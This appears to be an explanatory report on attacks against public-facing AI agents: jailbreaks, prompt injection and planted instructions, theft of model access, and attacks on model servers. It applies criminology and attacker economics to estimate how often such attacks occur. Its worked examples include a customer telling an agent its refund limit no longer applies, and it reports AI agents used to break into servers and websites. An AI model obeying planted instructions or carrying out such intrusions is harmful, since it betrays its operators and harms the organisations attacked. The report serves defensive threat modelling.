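# Who Attacks Public-Facing AI Agents and How Often

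## Background on public-facing agents, their attackers and how attacks are counted

A public-facing AI agent is an AI system that can use tools or take actions and that strangers can reach or influence over the internet. Shops put such agents on their websites to handle orders and complaints, and individuals use them to browse, answer email or run programs on a computer. This access also lets strangers attack the agents, and during 2026 security companies published large counts of attacks on AI systems. The counts use different units, and many of them give little information about who sent the traffic. It is a separate and harder problem to work out how many people are responsible for it, what they want, and how often an ordinary agent will encounter one of them.

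### What makes a system an agent

A language model on its own only turns text into text. An agent runs the model in a loop. As NIST (2025), the US standards institute, roughly describes it, software prompts the model, carries out whatever the output calls for (such as looking up an order), adds the result to the next prompt, and repeats. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) used a stricter definition for the 30 products it catalogued. An agent had to make at least three tool calls without help and have write access to a computer, so that it could change things as well as read them. Write access makes attacks more serious, because someone who fools an agent may get a refund or a copy of the customer list instead of just some bad text from a plain chatbot.

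The simplest public-facing agent is a customer-service agent on a shop's website, which anyone who opens the page can type to. A browsing assistant such as Perplexity Comet or ChatGPT Atlas opens pages and fills in forms for one user. Only that user gives it orders, but whoever wrote a page it opens can also put text in front of it. Some people host their own agents. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) works through the case of a lone developer who runs a booking business with the help of OpenClaw, an open-source agent. The developer sends it orders over the messaging app Telegram. It also answers customers' email, so any customer can write to it without having an account on it. It runs commands on the developer's machine and can query the database that holds every booking.

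### Three routes of attack

Strangers can attack an agent by talking to it, by targeting the server and software around it, or by planting text for it to read.

When an attack comes through conversation, the attacker is a user of the agent, and the two standard methods are the jailbreak and the prompt injection. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model do something it was safety-trained to refuse, such as explaining how to make an illegal drug. A prompt injection is meant to make the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of those of its operator or user. For example, a customer might tell a shop's agent that its refund limit no longer applies. The two overlap, since an attacker can use jailbreaking tricks to get an injection accepted. Injection works because a language model takes in instructions and data through the same channel. NIST likens this to SQL injection, a decades-old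 flaw in which a database runs a visitor's input as a command.

On the server route, the attacker treats the agent like any other software running on a machine. Part of that software may be a model server, a program that loads a model and answers requests for its output over a network. *OllamaDrama* (Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis, 2026) notes that Ollama, a popular model server, requires no password by default. If its owner exposes it to the internet by mistake, anyone can use the model. A model gateway, such as LiteLLM, routes requests to several AI models and often stores the keys used for paid access to them. An MCP server offers tools and data to agents through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard. The tools can include databases, code repositories and the workplace chat program Slack, according to Wiz's *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*. An intruder on this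 route may never send the language model a prompt, because stealing a password file or a key for paid model access is valuable enough.

Official work on agent security tends to pay less attention to attacks through the server. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) mentions flaws in login checks and memory management as risks that agents share with other software, then focuses on risks that come from the model. That focus makes sense for an agency looking for new problems, but an operator has to deal with both kinds of risk.

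On the content route, the attacker never contacts the agent. They place an instruction in a web page, an email or a file and wait for an agent to read it. This is usually called a planted instruction or indirect prompt injection. NIST calls the ability to send a model prompts "query access", and the ability to change material that the model will later take in "resource control". The difference affects counting, because a jailbreak attempt leaves a conversation in the operator's logs, often with an account attached, while a planted instruction leaves a web page that agents may read a thousand times or never. The harm from a planted instruction also tends to fall on the agent's own user.

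These attack routes can overlap. An intruder who finds an open model server can then talk to the model, and Van hamme and colleagues treat customer email as a channel for both direct and indirect injection.

### Who might attack

These are the candidates, in no order of frequency:

- Curious users who want to see what the agent will do.
- Pranksters who want a screenshot of it doing something silly.
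- Security researchers, and commercial scanners such as Shodan and Censys, which index machines connected to the internet. Because of them, Elzer and colleagues caution, one cannot call every uninvited request malicious, even on a server that has no real users.
- People after free model access. Running large models costs money, so stolen keys and open servers have a resale value. The trade site Techzine describes an operation that searched for open AI servers, checked that they worked, and sold access to them. The names for this are model-access theft and LLMjacking.
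- Cryptominers, who want the processor and do not care about the model.
- Fraudsters, who want refunds or customer data, or want an agent to steer its user to a fake login page.
- Competitors, who might want a rival's customer database or source code, and marketers, who want agents to recommend their product.
- Site owners defending their content, who plant text to turn agents away or to stop them from copying pages. The technique can be the same as an attacker's, though the aim is defensive.
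- Ransomware groups, who lock or steal an organisation's data and demand payment. To them an agent's server is one more way into the network.
- States, for espionage or sabotage.
- Autonomous AI agents.

The last entry, AI agents, is on the list because they may attack with very little human involvement, although a person normally launches them. Boero (2026), in *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS*, reports that an AI agent tried to break into a decoy server belonging to AWS, Amazon's cloud business, almost without human help. Shadowserver's *Agentic AI Attack Frameworks in the Wild* (2026) describes daily internet scans for 15 software packages built for such attacks. Zenity Labs, the research arm of a security company, caught strangers trying to run attack agents on decoy model servers so that someone else's model would power the attack. "AI agent" therefore describes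 a means of attack more than a motive. The thief or researcher behind the agent still belongs in another category, though it may not be possible to tell which one.

### What counts as one attack

A request is one message from a visitor's machine to a server, and its source address is the internet (IP) address it comes from. A session is a series of requests that seem to come from the same visitor. Elzer and colleagues, for example, group requests that share a source address and a browser label (the line of text by which software identifies itself), and end the session after 30 minutes without a request. An actor is the person, group or autonomous program behind a request or attack. A campaign is a set of requests or attacks that share tools, aims or infrastructure and so probably come from one actor. A successful incident is an attack that achieves at least part of the actor's aim.

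An invented hotel has a booking agent that chats with guests, runs on a server with a model gateway, and reads review sites. In one week, a commercial scanner probes the server every day. A thief searches for model keys from six IP addresses, finds a key, and uses two more addresses to run models at the hotel's expense. Two bored guests try jailbreaks in the chat window. A marketer for a rival hotel plants an instruction on a review site, which the agent reads four times but does not follow.

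| Who | Requests | Sessions | Source addresses | Campaigns | Actors | Successful incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial scanner | 70 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Key thief | 4,890 | 15 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two guests | 25 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Marketer | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 4,985 | 24 | 11 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The hotel could report 4,985, 24, 11, 6, 5 or 1 attacks that week, depending on how it counts them. If its manager decides that the scanner is harmless and the guests were only playing, two attackers remain. One of them, the marketer, does not appear in any column based on the server's logs.

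Real figures differ as widely, depending on whether they count addresses or sessions. GreyNoise, a company that watches internet scanning through its own sensors, recorded 91,403 sessions at decoy model servers between October 2025 and January 2026 and identified two campaigns. One used 62 addresses in 27 countries. GreyNoise thought it was probably the work of security researchers because it used standard tools of that trade, though its scale and a burst of activity over Christmas left some doubt. The other used two addresses and produced 80,469 of the sessions, and GreyNoise judged it to be the work of a professional building a list of targets. The probable researchers used 31 times as many addresses as the professional but produced at most 12% of the sessions.

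Even session counts can far exceed the number of attackers. *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys* (hrbrmstr, 2026) describes a thief who worked from six rented cloud machines over six days. The machines are counted as one operator because all six ran the same playbook. Each run cycled through between 43 and 473 forged browser labels, so one run could register as several hundred sessions under the rule that Elzer and colleagues use. The 972 attacks a day that Techzine reports for the resale operation need the same caution, because they are also sessions and three linked actors were behind the whole campaign.

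### From counts to base rates

A base rate is the number of attacks of a stated kind (N) per unit of exposure (E), or r = N / E. Exposure is the amount of opportunity for attack over which the attacks are counted, measured in units such as decoy-days, conversations or pages read. Calculating a base rate requires a definition of attack, a count of attacks and a measure of exposure, but headline figures often include only the count.

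Suppose the hotel's agent held 2,000 conversations that week and opened 8,000 pages. There were jailbreak attempts in 2 of the 2,000 conversations, or 1 in 1,000. The agent read a planted instruction on 4 of 8,000 page reads, or 1 in 2,000, though it was the same text each time. There was one thief on the server in seven server-days. These rates have different denominators, so their sum would be meaningless. The page-read rate also wouldn't apply to another hotel whose agent never opened a review site.

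Exposure also affects trends in attack counts. Boero reports that attempts on AI systems in AWS's decoy network rose by about 800% in six months, but whether that means more attackers depends partly on how many decoys were online at the start and end of that period.

### Why the assumed attacker matters

A threat model is a stated set of assumptions about who might attack a system, what they want, what they can do and what they can reach. Operators use it to decide which defences to buy and which tests to run. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an adversary by position (outsider, user or supplier), knowledge of the system, goal, and persistence. *SoK* (2026), another survey of attacks on agents, sorts adversaries into classes, including outsiders without privileges and attackers who compromise a component the agent depends on. Neither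 scheme includes how often each type of attacker appears.

In the OpenClaw case, Van hamme and colleagues start from a standard list of threat sources, from lone individuals to states, and keep those with a credible motive and a way in. For the developer's booking business, they keep a malicious customer, a competitor, an opportunistic outsider, and accidents caused by the agent's own errors. They rate the likelihood of each attack by comparing the attacker's skill with the skill the attack requires, then judging how well existing controls would stop it. They combine likelihood and impact into a score of up to 9.

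The risk that a customer emails the agent hidden instructions to extract other customers' records scores 9, the maximum. Confining the agent's commands to a container without network access leaves the score at 9, because the agent can still send the records out by email or in a chat message. Restricting whom it may email and filtering the links in its messages lower the score to 3. The risk that the agent will garble the bookings by itself scores 6, and giving it read-only access to the database cuts that risk to 3.

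"Likelihood" here means the chance that an attack works if a given attacker tries it. It ignores how often such an attacker tries, so a customer who attacks once in ten years counts as much as one who attacks every week. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that their likelihoods rest on expert judgement, and suggest that operational logs could improve them. Their three human adversaries all attack through email or web pages. Nobody on their list scans the internet for open servers and key files, as hrbrmstr's thief did. That may be right for a workstation behind an office firewall, but it would be a serious gap for the same agent on a public cloud machine.

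Respondents to a NIST request for information widely agreed that security worries hold back the adoption of agents, according to a summary by NIST staff (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026, *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information*). Yet Zenity Labs' *What You Don’t Know Can Hurt You* argues that AI security research still happens mostly in the laboratory, where researchers end up observing themselves. Zenity sells protection for agents and so has an interest in making this argument, but *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025), which reviews the academic literature, gives it some support. The survey found that most papers on threats to agents assume much the same attacker, an outsider with no special privileges who works through channels the agent already reads. It attributes this partly to convenience, since attacks that need no special access are the easiest to study.

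## Criminology and the opportunity to attack an agent

Routine activity theory, one of the most cited theories in criminology, begins with the opportunity for a crime, whereas threat models usually begin with the attacker. It deals with why a burglar broke into a particular house on a particular afternoon, not why the person became a burglar. Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson proposed it in *Social Change and Crime Rate Trends* (1979) for crimes in which an offender comes into direct contact with a person or their property. Such a crime requires a motivated offender and a suitable target to meet at one time and place without a capable guardian. The guardians Cohen and Felson had in mind were mostly not police officers but neighbours, relatives and passers-by, whose presence is often enough to deter a thief.

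Cohen and Felson wanted to explain why American crime had risen while living conditions improved. Between 1960 and 1975, the reported robbery rate rose by 263% and the burglary rate by 200%, even though urban poverty and unemployment fell during the 1960s. They argued that people had started spending more time away from home and owning things that were easier to steal. The share of households with nobody home at eight in the morning grew by almost half between 1960 and 1971. The lightest television in the Sears catalogue weighed 38 pounds in 1960 and 15 pounds in 1970.

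To test this, Cohen and Felson calculated a "household activity ratio" for each year from 1947 to 1974. They added the number of employed married women living with their husbands to the number of households without a married couple, then divided the sum by the total number of households. The ratio rose and fell with the rates of all five crimes they examined, including burglary and homicide. This is fairly weak evidence by itself, because many things rose in the United States over those years. The change in when and where burglaries happened is harder to explain another way. Daytime break-ins at homes went from 16% of all burglaries in 1960 to 33% in 1975.

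The 1979 paper also lists what makes a target suitable, and Felson later turned the list into a checklist called VIVA. Value is what the target is worth to the offender, in money or otherwise. Inertia is whatever makes the target hard to carry off or overpower, such as weight. Visibility is how easily offenders can find out that it exists, and access is how easily they can get to it.

### Time and place on the internet

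It is unclear what meeting "at one time and place" means online. *The Novelty of 'Cybercrime'* (Yar, 2005) concludes that much, but not all, of the theory applies to the internet. *Environmental Criminology and cybercrime* (Miró-Llinares and Moneva, 2020) traces Yar's doubts to distance and time. Burglars tend to work near places they know, so burglary becomes less common farther from those places. The internet has no such distances, and sites come and go. Online activity also follows no regular schedule, which makes it hard to say when an offender and a target are together.

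Dutch figures for 2016 support the point about distance. Statistics Netherlands' *Three-quarters of cybercrime cases not reported*, based on a survey of more than 80,000 residents, reports that city dwellers were nearly twice as likely as rural people to be victims of traditional crime. Cybercrime rates did not differ significantly, with 11% of people in urban municipalities and 10% in rural ones saying they had been victims.

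Timing still seems to matter in online crime. In *Daily Trends and Origin of Computer-Focused Crimes*, Maimon, Kamerdze and colleagues (2013) used the 2007 to 2009 records of a system that detects and blocks attacks on a large university's network. The attacks were attempts to exploit software flaws, scans for open services, and floods of traffic meant to knock machines offline. They were more frequent during the university's business hours. This may be only because laptops are switched off at midnight, but that still means offender and target have to meet in time. Maimon and colleagues also found that when the network had more users from a given foreign country, more attacks came from IP addresses in that country. That result needs more caution, because the attacker may not be where the address is.

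Defenders of the theory have answered Yar by broadening what counts as a meeting. Miró-Llinares and Moneva point out that the victim of a phishing email has to open it, so offender and victim do meet in the inbox, though hours apart. They call such locations "cyber places". They also argue that the internet makes meetings more likely, because an offender can leave something behind and go away while victims keep coming across it. An attacker can likewise plant an instruction and leave it for AI agents to come across.

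Two more terms from the geography of crime fit agents well. A crime generator is a place where offences happen because so many people pass through, such as a car park during a concert. A review site that thousands of agents read could be a generator for planted instructions. A crime attractor is a place that offenders seek out for what it holds, such as a jeweller's shop. A model gateway that holds many paid API keys could be an attractor for thieves.

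*Cyber routine activity theory*, an encyclopaedia entry on the adapted version, still defines an opportunity by elements that converge in time and space. But if, as this defence holds, an offender and a target can meet at any hour through any stored piece of text, that condition rules out very little. The theory's predictions then depend almost entirely on visibility, access and guardians, and whether these can predict attacks is an empirical question.

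### Tests on victims and on decoys

Leukfeldt and Yar (2016), in *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime*, tested the elements on a Dutch sample of 9,161 people, estimating how value, visibility, accessibility and guardianship each affected the risk of falling victim to six kinds of cybercrime. Visibility clearly mattered. Results for accessibility and personal guardianship (roughly, how careful and knowledgeable someone is) varied by crime. Value and technical guardianship, such as antivirus software, had almost no effect.

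The result on value makes sense if most offenders target people indiscriminately, because someone who sends a million emails doesn't know which recipients are rich. The result on technical guardianship is harder to interpret because people often install protective software after something has gone wrong, which can hide the software's benefit in a survey taken at one point in time.

*Online behaviour, life stressors and profit-motivated cybercrime victimisation*, a 2023 report from the Australian Institute of Criminology, describes the finding on visibility as consistent across studies, but it cites Leukfeldt and Yar's own paper for this, so it adds little independent support. The report also lists other studies that link particular online habits to particular crimes, such as online shopping and banking to identity theft. *A Systematic Literature Review of Routine Activity Theory's Applicability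 in Cybercrimes* covers less consistent results, including an earlier study by Leukfeldt in which neither people's online activities nor their accessibility raised their risk. Results on guardianship also vary. Huber, Pospisil and colleagues (2025), in *Cybercrime Victimisation and Categorization*, surveyed a representative sample of Austrians and found that levels of guardianship differed between victims of financial, data and personal cybercrime. A single score for "guardianship" probably combines precautions that work against different threats.

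These are all surveys of people, who shop, date and open email. Experiments on computers are closer to the case of an agent. In *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, Maimon, Alper and colleagues (2014) set up decoys, which are fake systems that nobody has a legitimate reason to log in to. Each decoy rejected every login until a visitor had made a preset number of attempts, then let the visitor in. About half of the intruders then saw a banner warning that the system was monitored, that unauthorised use could bring civil or criminal penalties, and that the institution might pass evidence to the police. The researchers assigned the banner at random, so any difference between the groups should be due to the banner.

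The first experiment had 86 decoys and 1,058 intrusions, and the second had 502 decoys and 3,768 intrusions. Intruders who saw the banner stayed for a shorter time than the others, but they did not leave at once and they came back just as often. Maimon and colleagues had expected something like this, based on a branch of deterrence theory in which a threat makes offenders more cautious without making them stop.

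CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department site that rates crime-prevention programmes, reviewed this study along with two later trials by overlapping teams and rated the banner "Ineffective". It counts 971 intrusions in the first experiment rather than 1,058 and does not explain the difference. In one of the later trials, intruders broke into 660 decoys over seven months in 2013, and a shorter banner made no significant difference to whether they typed any commands or returned. The other trial examined whether intruders browsed files or changed file permissions, and also found no effect. It too had 502 decoys, probably the same machines as in the second experiment, so the three trials are not fully independent. Holt (2017), in *On the Value of Honeypots to Produce Policy Recommendations*, notes that the banner did least to deter intruders with administrator rights, who accounted for 415 of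 the 553 incidents in that trial.

The banner may have done so little partly because often nobody was reading it. In the 2013 trial, intruders typed commands in only 1,318 of 2,942 incidents, or 45%. Many of the rest may have been password-guessing programs that logged in, recorded the success and left. An AI agent doing the same job would at least process the text. The researchers also never acted on the banner's warning. They let intruders use a decoy for 30 days, so anyone who came back could see that nothing had happened after the first visit. These trials did not test whether guardians matter online, because the decoys only displayed a notice about one.

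### An agent as the target

Published applications of the theory deal with people, websites and networks. When AI appears in this literature, it seems to be as a possible guardian rather than a target. The mapping below therefore extends the theory by analogy, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Element | Conversation | Server | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | Refunds, customer data, a funny screenshot | Model keys, computing power, stored passwords | Whatever the agent can do or see on its user's behalf |
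| Inertia | Refund limits, human approval of large sums | Spending caps, keys that expire | Limits on what the agent may send, and to whom |
| Visibility | A chat window on a public page | An entry in the index of a scanner such as Shodan | Regular reading of pages where strangers can write |
| Access | No account needed | No password needed | An agent that opens whatever it comes across |
| Guardians | The model's refusals, staff who read the logs | Monitoring, a model provider who can cancel a key | The model's refusals, filters, a user who is watching |

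Value means value to the offender, which can differ greatly from the agent's value to its owner. A hobbyist's forgotten test server and a hospital's booking agent may hold keys to the same paid model with the same spending limit. Someone stealing model access would value both equally, but a prankster would target only the hospital's agent, because a screenshot of a hobbyist's bot saying something rude would be of no use to them.

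Inertia almost disappears. A thief in 1970 had to carry the 15-pound television, whereas a model key is a short line of text, and its owner keeps a copy and may notice nothing until the bill comes. Operators have to add inertia back deliberately, and most entries in that row of the table are ways to do so. For example, a capped key stops working once a thief has used it up to the cap.

Visibility differs by route. Attackers can find a server they have never heard of, because scanning software can work through internet addresses one after another. A chat agent is visible to people who visit the site, so a well-known brand's agent is more visible. A browsing assistant may be invisible to the attacker, who can still see the kind of page that agents tend to open.

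An agent's guardians can include its login, its monitoring and the model's own refusals. A login could count as either a guardian or a lack of access, and anyone testing the theory has to choose one in advance to avoid counting the same password twice. Monitoring is a guardian only if someone looks at the alerts and acts on them, as the banner trials showed. Refusals are an unusual guardian because, on the conversation and content routes, the attacker is trying to persuade the same model that is supposed to stop the attack. On the server route, refusals give little protection even when a thief does prompt the model, because a thief who uses it for ordinary work makes no requests it would refuse.

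The company that provides the model sits above all of these. It can suspend accounts and cancel keys, and it sees the traffic of many customers at once. *Guardians upon high* (Williams, 2016), a study of survey data on online identity theft in Europe, offers a rough parallel. It found that country-level protection, such as a national cyber security strategy, changed how much difference people's own technical precautions made. If providers have a similar effect, the same careless setup would be riskier with some providers than with others. Someone who runs an openly downloadable model on their own machine has no provider watching over them.

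### Predictions

On the server route, visibility and a missing password should predict attacks better than the agent's importance does. An experiment could set up identical decoys, label half as belonging to a hospital and half to a hobbyist, and vary within each half whether they require a password and whether they appear in scanners' indexes. It would have to count probes separately from actual use. A scanner can't detect a password requirement until it probes the server, so passwords should have little effect on the number of probes and a large effect on what follows. If the hospital label mattered more than the missing password, that would count against the theory on this route. The prediction covers most attacks, but not those by a ransomware group or a state that has chosen a particular hospital.

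A second prediction is that how often an agent encounters planted instructions should depend on what it reads, and hardly at all on how many people know it exists. If one copy of an agent reads only its owner's documents and another reads customer reviews and incoming email, the second should encounter far more planted instructions per thousand items read. The rate should be similar for an obscure agent and a famous one that read the same material.

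The university network suggests a third prediction, about timing. Attacks through conversation should follow the waking hours of the agent's ordinary users, because many of the people who try a jailbreak are themselves users with spare time. A cloud server is reachable all night, so attacks on it should follow the attackers' schedules, or no schedule if the attacks come from software that runs continuously. Moving the same service to customers in another time zone should therefore shift the timing of conversational attacks but not of attacks on the server.

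Finally, a guardian that intervenes should be more effective than one that only issues a warning. A notice in the chat window that staff review all conversations should have about as little effect on the number of attempts as the banner had on intrusions. Suspending an account after a few attempts, or capping what a stolen key can buy, should reduce repeat attacks and losses. An operator could easily test this by randomly assigning the rules, but would need to do so by account rather than by conversation so that each person always faces the same rules.

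### What the theory leaves out

Cohen and Felson, in a phrase that Yar quotes, "take criminal inclination as given". They assumed that there are always enough people willing to commit a crime and looked at what those people have to work with. For agents this is a large omission, and a little algebra shows what it does to a forecast. Suppose that M offenders are active and that each attacks agent i at an average rate sᵢ, which depends on how suitable and how well guarded the agent is. The expected number of attacks on that agent is then

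λᵢ = M × sᵢ

and for any two agents λ₁ / λ₂ = s₁ / s₂, because M cancels. Say that each thief attacks an open server 0.02 times a week and a guarded one 0.005 times. With 1,000 thieves about, the open server can expect 20 attacks a week and the guarded one 5. With 10,000 thieves the figures are 200 and 50. The theory is about the ratio of four to one, and someone who knows only the ratio cannot tell an operator whether to expect 20 attacks or 200.

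The ratio of attacks on two agents is reliable only when offenders want the same things. Suppose the guarded server belongs to a famous brand whose chat agent attracts pranksters, while the open server is obscure. Each prankster attacks the guarded server 0.1 times a week and the open one 0.01 times. If 1,000 thieves make 20 attacks a week on the open server and 5 on the guarded one, adding 100 pranksters brings the totals to 21 and 15. With 1,000 pranksters, the totals are 30 and 105, so the guarded server is now attacked more often, although neither agent has changed. Criminologists know less about such pranksters than about thieves. *An Examination of Motivation and Routine Activity Theory to Account for Cyberattacks* reports that most academic research on hacking concerns hacking for profit. It therefore tested routine activity theory on the defacement of Dutch websites and took the attackers'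 motives into account.

Cohen and Felson's theory explained a rise in the number of crimes while holding motivation fixed. Attacks on agents could increase in the same way. If operators put twice as many unguarded agents online, attacks could rise a good deal without any new attackers.

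## The economics of choosing a target

Most people with weak passwords never lose an account because of them. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) cites a survey in which 90% of people reused passwords across accounts and 20% had used a pet's name or a significant date. Yet estimates at the time were that fewer than 5% of users had an account hijacked in a given year. The paper's main explanation is that most of these weaknesses would cost an attacker more to exploit than they would bring in.

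### Attacking a crowd

People often say that security is only as good as its weakest link. They have in mind one attacker facing one defender. The attacker will find the easiest way in, so the defender has to close every gap. This cannot be true of the internet as a whole, because two billion users (the figure in 2011) could not each have an attacker studying them. Florêncio and Herley instead model a crowd of attackers, each of whom runs the same attack on a large number of people. If attacker j uses an attack of kind k on N people, the expected profit is

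Uⱼ(k) = (1 − Pr{SP}) × Σᵢ Pr{eᵢ(k)} Gᵢ − Cⱼ(N, k)

Here eᵢ(k) is person i's effort to defend against this kind of attack, and Pr{eᵢ(k)} is the chance that the attack gets through, which falls as effort rises. Gᵢ is what the attacker gains from person i if the attack gets through, and the sum runs over all N people. Pr{SP} is the chance that a service provider, such as a bank that spots a strange transfer, steps in and leaves the attacker with nothing. Cⱼ(N, k) is the cost of attacking all N people.

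An attacker who cares about only one person can pick whichever attack has the best chance of success for its cost, which will be the one that goes through the weakest link. But giving one person that much attention is expensive. As Florêncio and Herley put it, a spammer might reach 350 million people for $100 but could not reach 3.5 million for $1. An attacker who targets millions of people needs a method that is profitable on average across all of them, including those on whom it fails.

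Their best-known example is a bank account that holds $100 and has the name of the owner's dog as its password. Suppose that 1% of customers choose such a password, that a program could find the dog's name online for 1% of customers, and that it could find the bank username for 1%. The attack then opens one account in a million. If 100 attackers try this, they all get into the same accounts and have to share the money, so each earns an average of a ten-thousandth of a cent per person attacked.

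An attack may also go unused because an easier one is just as profitable. Researchers had found a way around the PIN check on European bank cards, but European shops also accepted American cards, which lacked the check, so thieves had little reason to use the workaround. If banks stop most fraudulent transfers, so that Pr{SP} is close to 1, few attacks on their customers are profitable, however careless the customers are.

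People with a bad security habit are protected by everyone else, as long as few others share that habit. How far this protects AI agents depends on how easily attackers can tell weak agents from strong ones. An attacker can't see from outside who uses a dog's name as a password. But a single request reveals that a model server has no password, so its owner isn't protected by the thousands of owners who did set one. Planted instructions are more like the dog's-name password, because the attacker can't tell in advance which agents will read the page, which of those will follow the instructions, and what they have that is worth stealing.

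The model covers attackers who want money and do not know their victims. Florêncio and Herley leave out attacks motivated by curiosity, revenge or fame, as well as the long-running intrusions usually blamed on states. They also studied consumers, not companies. A bored hotel guest who tries to make the booking agent swear earns nothing, so a profit calculation cannot predict how often guests do this. The weakest-link view may still be right for a company valuable enough for an attacker to single out.

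### When good targets are rare

Attackers waste effort on people who turn out to be worth nothing to them. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, treats these as the attacker's false positives. Call a target viable if attacking it yields a net gain G, and suppose that attacking any other target loses the cost of the attempt, C. If a share d of all targets is viable, attacking everyone earns dG − (1 − d)C per target on average. This is positive only if

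d > C / (G + C)

If 1% of targets are viable, a success has to bring in more than 99 times what a failure costs for the attacker to profit on average. If attempts cost nothing, as is roughly true of spam, a single viable target is enough.

Attackers who cannot afford to attack everyone have to choose targets, and when viable targets become scarcer, both the number of victims and the attacker's profit fall more than proportionally. In one of Herley's cases, a success gains nine times what a failure costs, and the attacker, shown one viable target and one dud, would pick the viable one 90% of the time. If 10% of the population is viable, the attacker profits most by attacking 81.8% of the viable targets and 18.2% of the duds. If only 1% is viable, the most profitable plan reaches just 34% of the viable targets, because pursuing the rest would mean paying to attack too many duds. This tenfold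 drop in density cuts the share of the population that falls victim by a factor of 24, from 8.18% to 0.34%. The attacker's profit, calculated from the same numbers, falls about thirtyfold.

This is also Herley's answer to the question in the title. Emails cost the scammer almost nothing to send, but keeping up a long correspondence with each person who replies takes much more work. A ridiculous story about West African riches puts off people who would have become suspicious later, so the replies come from the most gullible. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley has no data on which emails succeed. Perhaps beginners send most of the Nigerian ones because the format is old and cheap, and mostly fail. The objection does not affect the condition on d, which is only arithmetic, but it is a fair warning against assuming that every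 attack in circulation is profitable.

For a thief of model access, a false positive might be a decoy or an open server whose model is too small to resell. Herley suggests that defenders could create false positives on purpose. Suppose checking an open server costs a thief $1 of effort and a usable one brings a net gain of $19. The thief breaks even if 5% of open servers are usable and makes money if 8% are. Adding enough decoys to double the number of apparently open servers would cut that share from 8% to 4%, and the thief would lose money, at least until someone worked out how to recognise the decoys.

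### Attackers who avoid work

An exploit is code or a method that takes advantage of a particular software flaw, and someone has to develop it. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015) examines how often attackers develop new exploits, using the antivirus company Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers. For any given version of a program, a single flaw accounted for the great majority of attacks. Attackers kept using an exploit for two years before replacing it. The arrival of new exploits depended on how fast users updated the software, not on how long people had known about the flaw.

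Attackers tend to keep using an old exploit while it still works on plenty of machines, because a second one would gain them little. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, attribute this to the large fixed cost of developing an exploit. Many companies nevertheless plan their defences as if attackers might exploit every flaw present.

A simplified version of the argument shows why updates matter. Suppose an exploit worked on 100,000 machines when it was new, each machine is worth $1 per campaign, and a replacement that works on all 100,000 would cost $50,000 to develop. An attacker planning one more campaign would earn more by developing the replacement only after the old exploit works on fewer than 50,000 machines. That takes 23 months if owners fix 3% of the remaining vulnerable machines each month, and seven months if they fix 10%.

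Symantec's records may make attackers look lazier than they are, because antivirus software is best at recognising attacks that somebody has seen before. The records also contain little information about attackers who pick a single victim. Allodi and Massacci found little or no data on such attackers, so they restrict their model to mass attackers.

An open model server requires no exploit, which makes it a nearly ideal target for attackers who want to do little work. Jailbreaks and planted instructions have to work on the current model, and AI companies now replace their models every few months. Wording that fooled one model may fail on the next, so attackers may have to redo their work more often than they would for an ordinary program. But rewriting a paragraph takes much less work than developing an exploit.

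### Three attacks on agents compared

The same arithmetic works for attacks on agents. Let F be the fixed cost of preparing an attack, N the number of targets, c the cost per target, p the chance of success on each and g the gain from a success. Then

expected profit = N × (p × g − c) − F

All the inputs below are invented. The chance of success accounts for the risk that a provider or bank steps in before the attacker profits. For the planted instruction, each time an agent reads the text counts as one "target".

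| Attack | Fixed cost (F) | Targets (N) | Cost per target (c) | Chance of success (p) | Gain per success (g) | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing model access from open servers | $1,000 | 100,000 | $0.01 | 1% | $5 | $3,000 |
| Generic planted instruction | $2,000 | 100,000 | $0.01 | 0.01% | $50 | −$2,500 |
| Attack tailored to one company's agent | $1,000 | 1 | $15,000 | 10% | $100,000 | −$6,000 |

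Only the theft of model access is profitable. It costs $2,000 and yields 1,000 servers worth $5 each, or $5,000 in total. It makes money because successes are common and the thief can use the stolen access or sell it as it is.

The planted instruction costs about as much to spread and is worth ten times as much when it works, but it works only ten times in 100,000 readings. The agent has to obey, it has to have access to something valuable, and the stolen data or money has to reach the attacker. If each of these happened about one time in 20, the chance of all three would be about one in 8,000, close to the figure in the table. The attack would break even if its success rate were six times higher. An attacker with a more modest aim, such as getting agents to recommend a product, skips some of these steps and may profit from the same technique.

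The tailored attack has by far the best chance of success but still loses money, because it takes $15,000 of work to attack a single company. It would be profitable against a company worth more than $160,000 to the attacker. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* explains that someone who puts effort into each victim reaches far fewer people than someone who attacks in bulk, and has to make up for it by choosing victims of above-average value. This requires value to be concentrated in a few targets and visible from outside. A crypto exchange's support agent probably meets these conditions, but a small hotel's booking agent would meet them only if the attacker had some reason to think that this hotel, unlike thousands of others, was worth robbing.

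Different inputs would give different winners. The signs depend most on p and g, the two quantities that outsiders find hardest to observe.

### When attacks become cheaper

The cost of attack has been falling quickly. Reuters' *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who left nearly all the work to AI agents. From late September 2026, the agents tried to break into more than 1,200 shopping websites and succeeded at those of more than 100 companies, including the tractor maker Deere. The hacker's instructions were fewer than 100 Chinese characters long, and a successful break-in typically took the agents around 23 hours. Snorre Fagerland of the security company NorForge, who watched the campaign through control panels the hacker had left open on the internet, estimated that it used about $5,000 worth of AI model time, or about $50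 per successful break-in.

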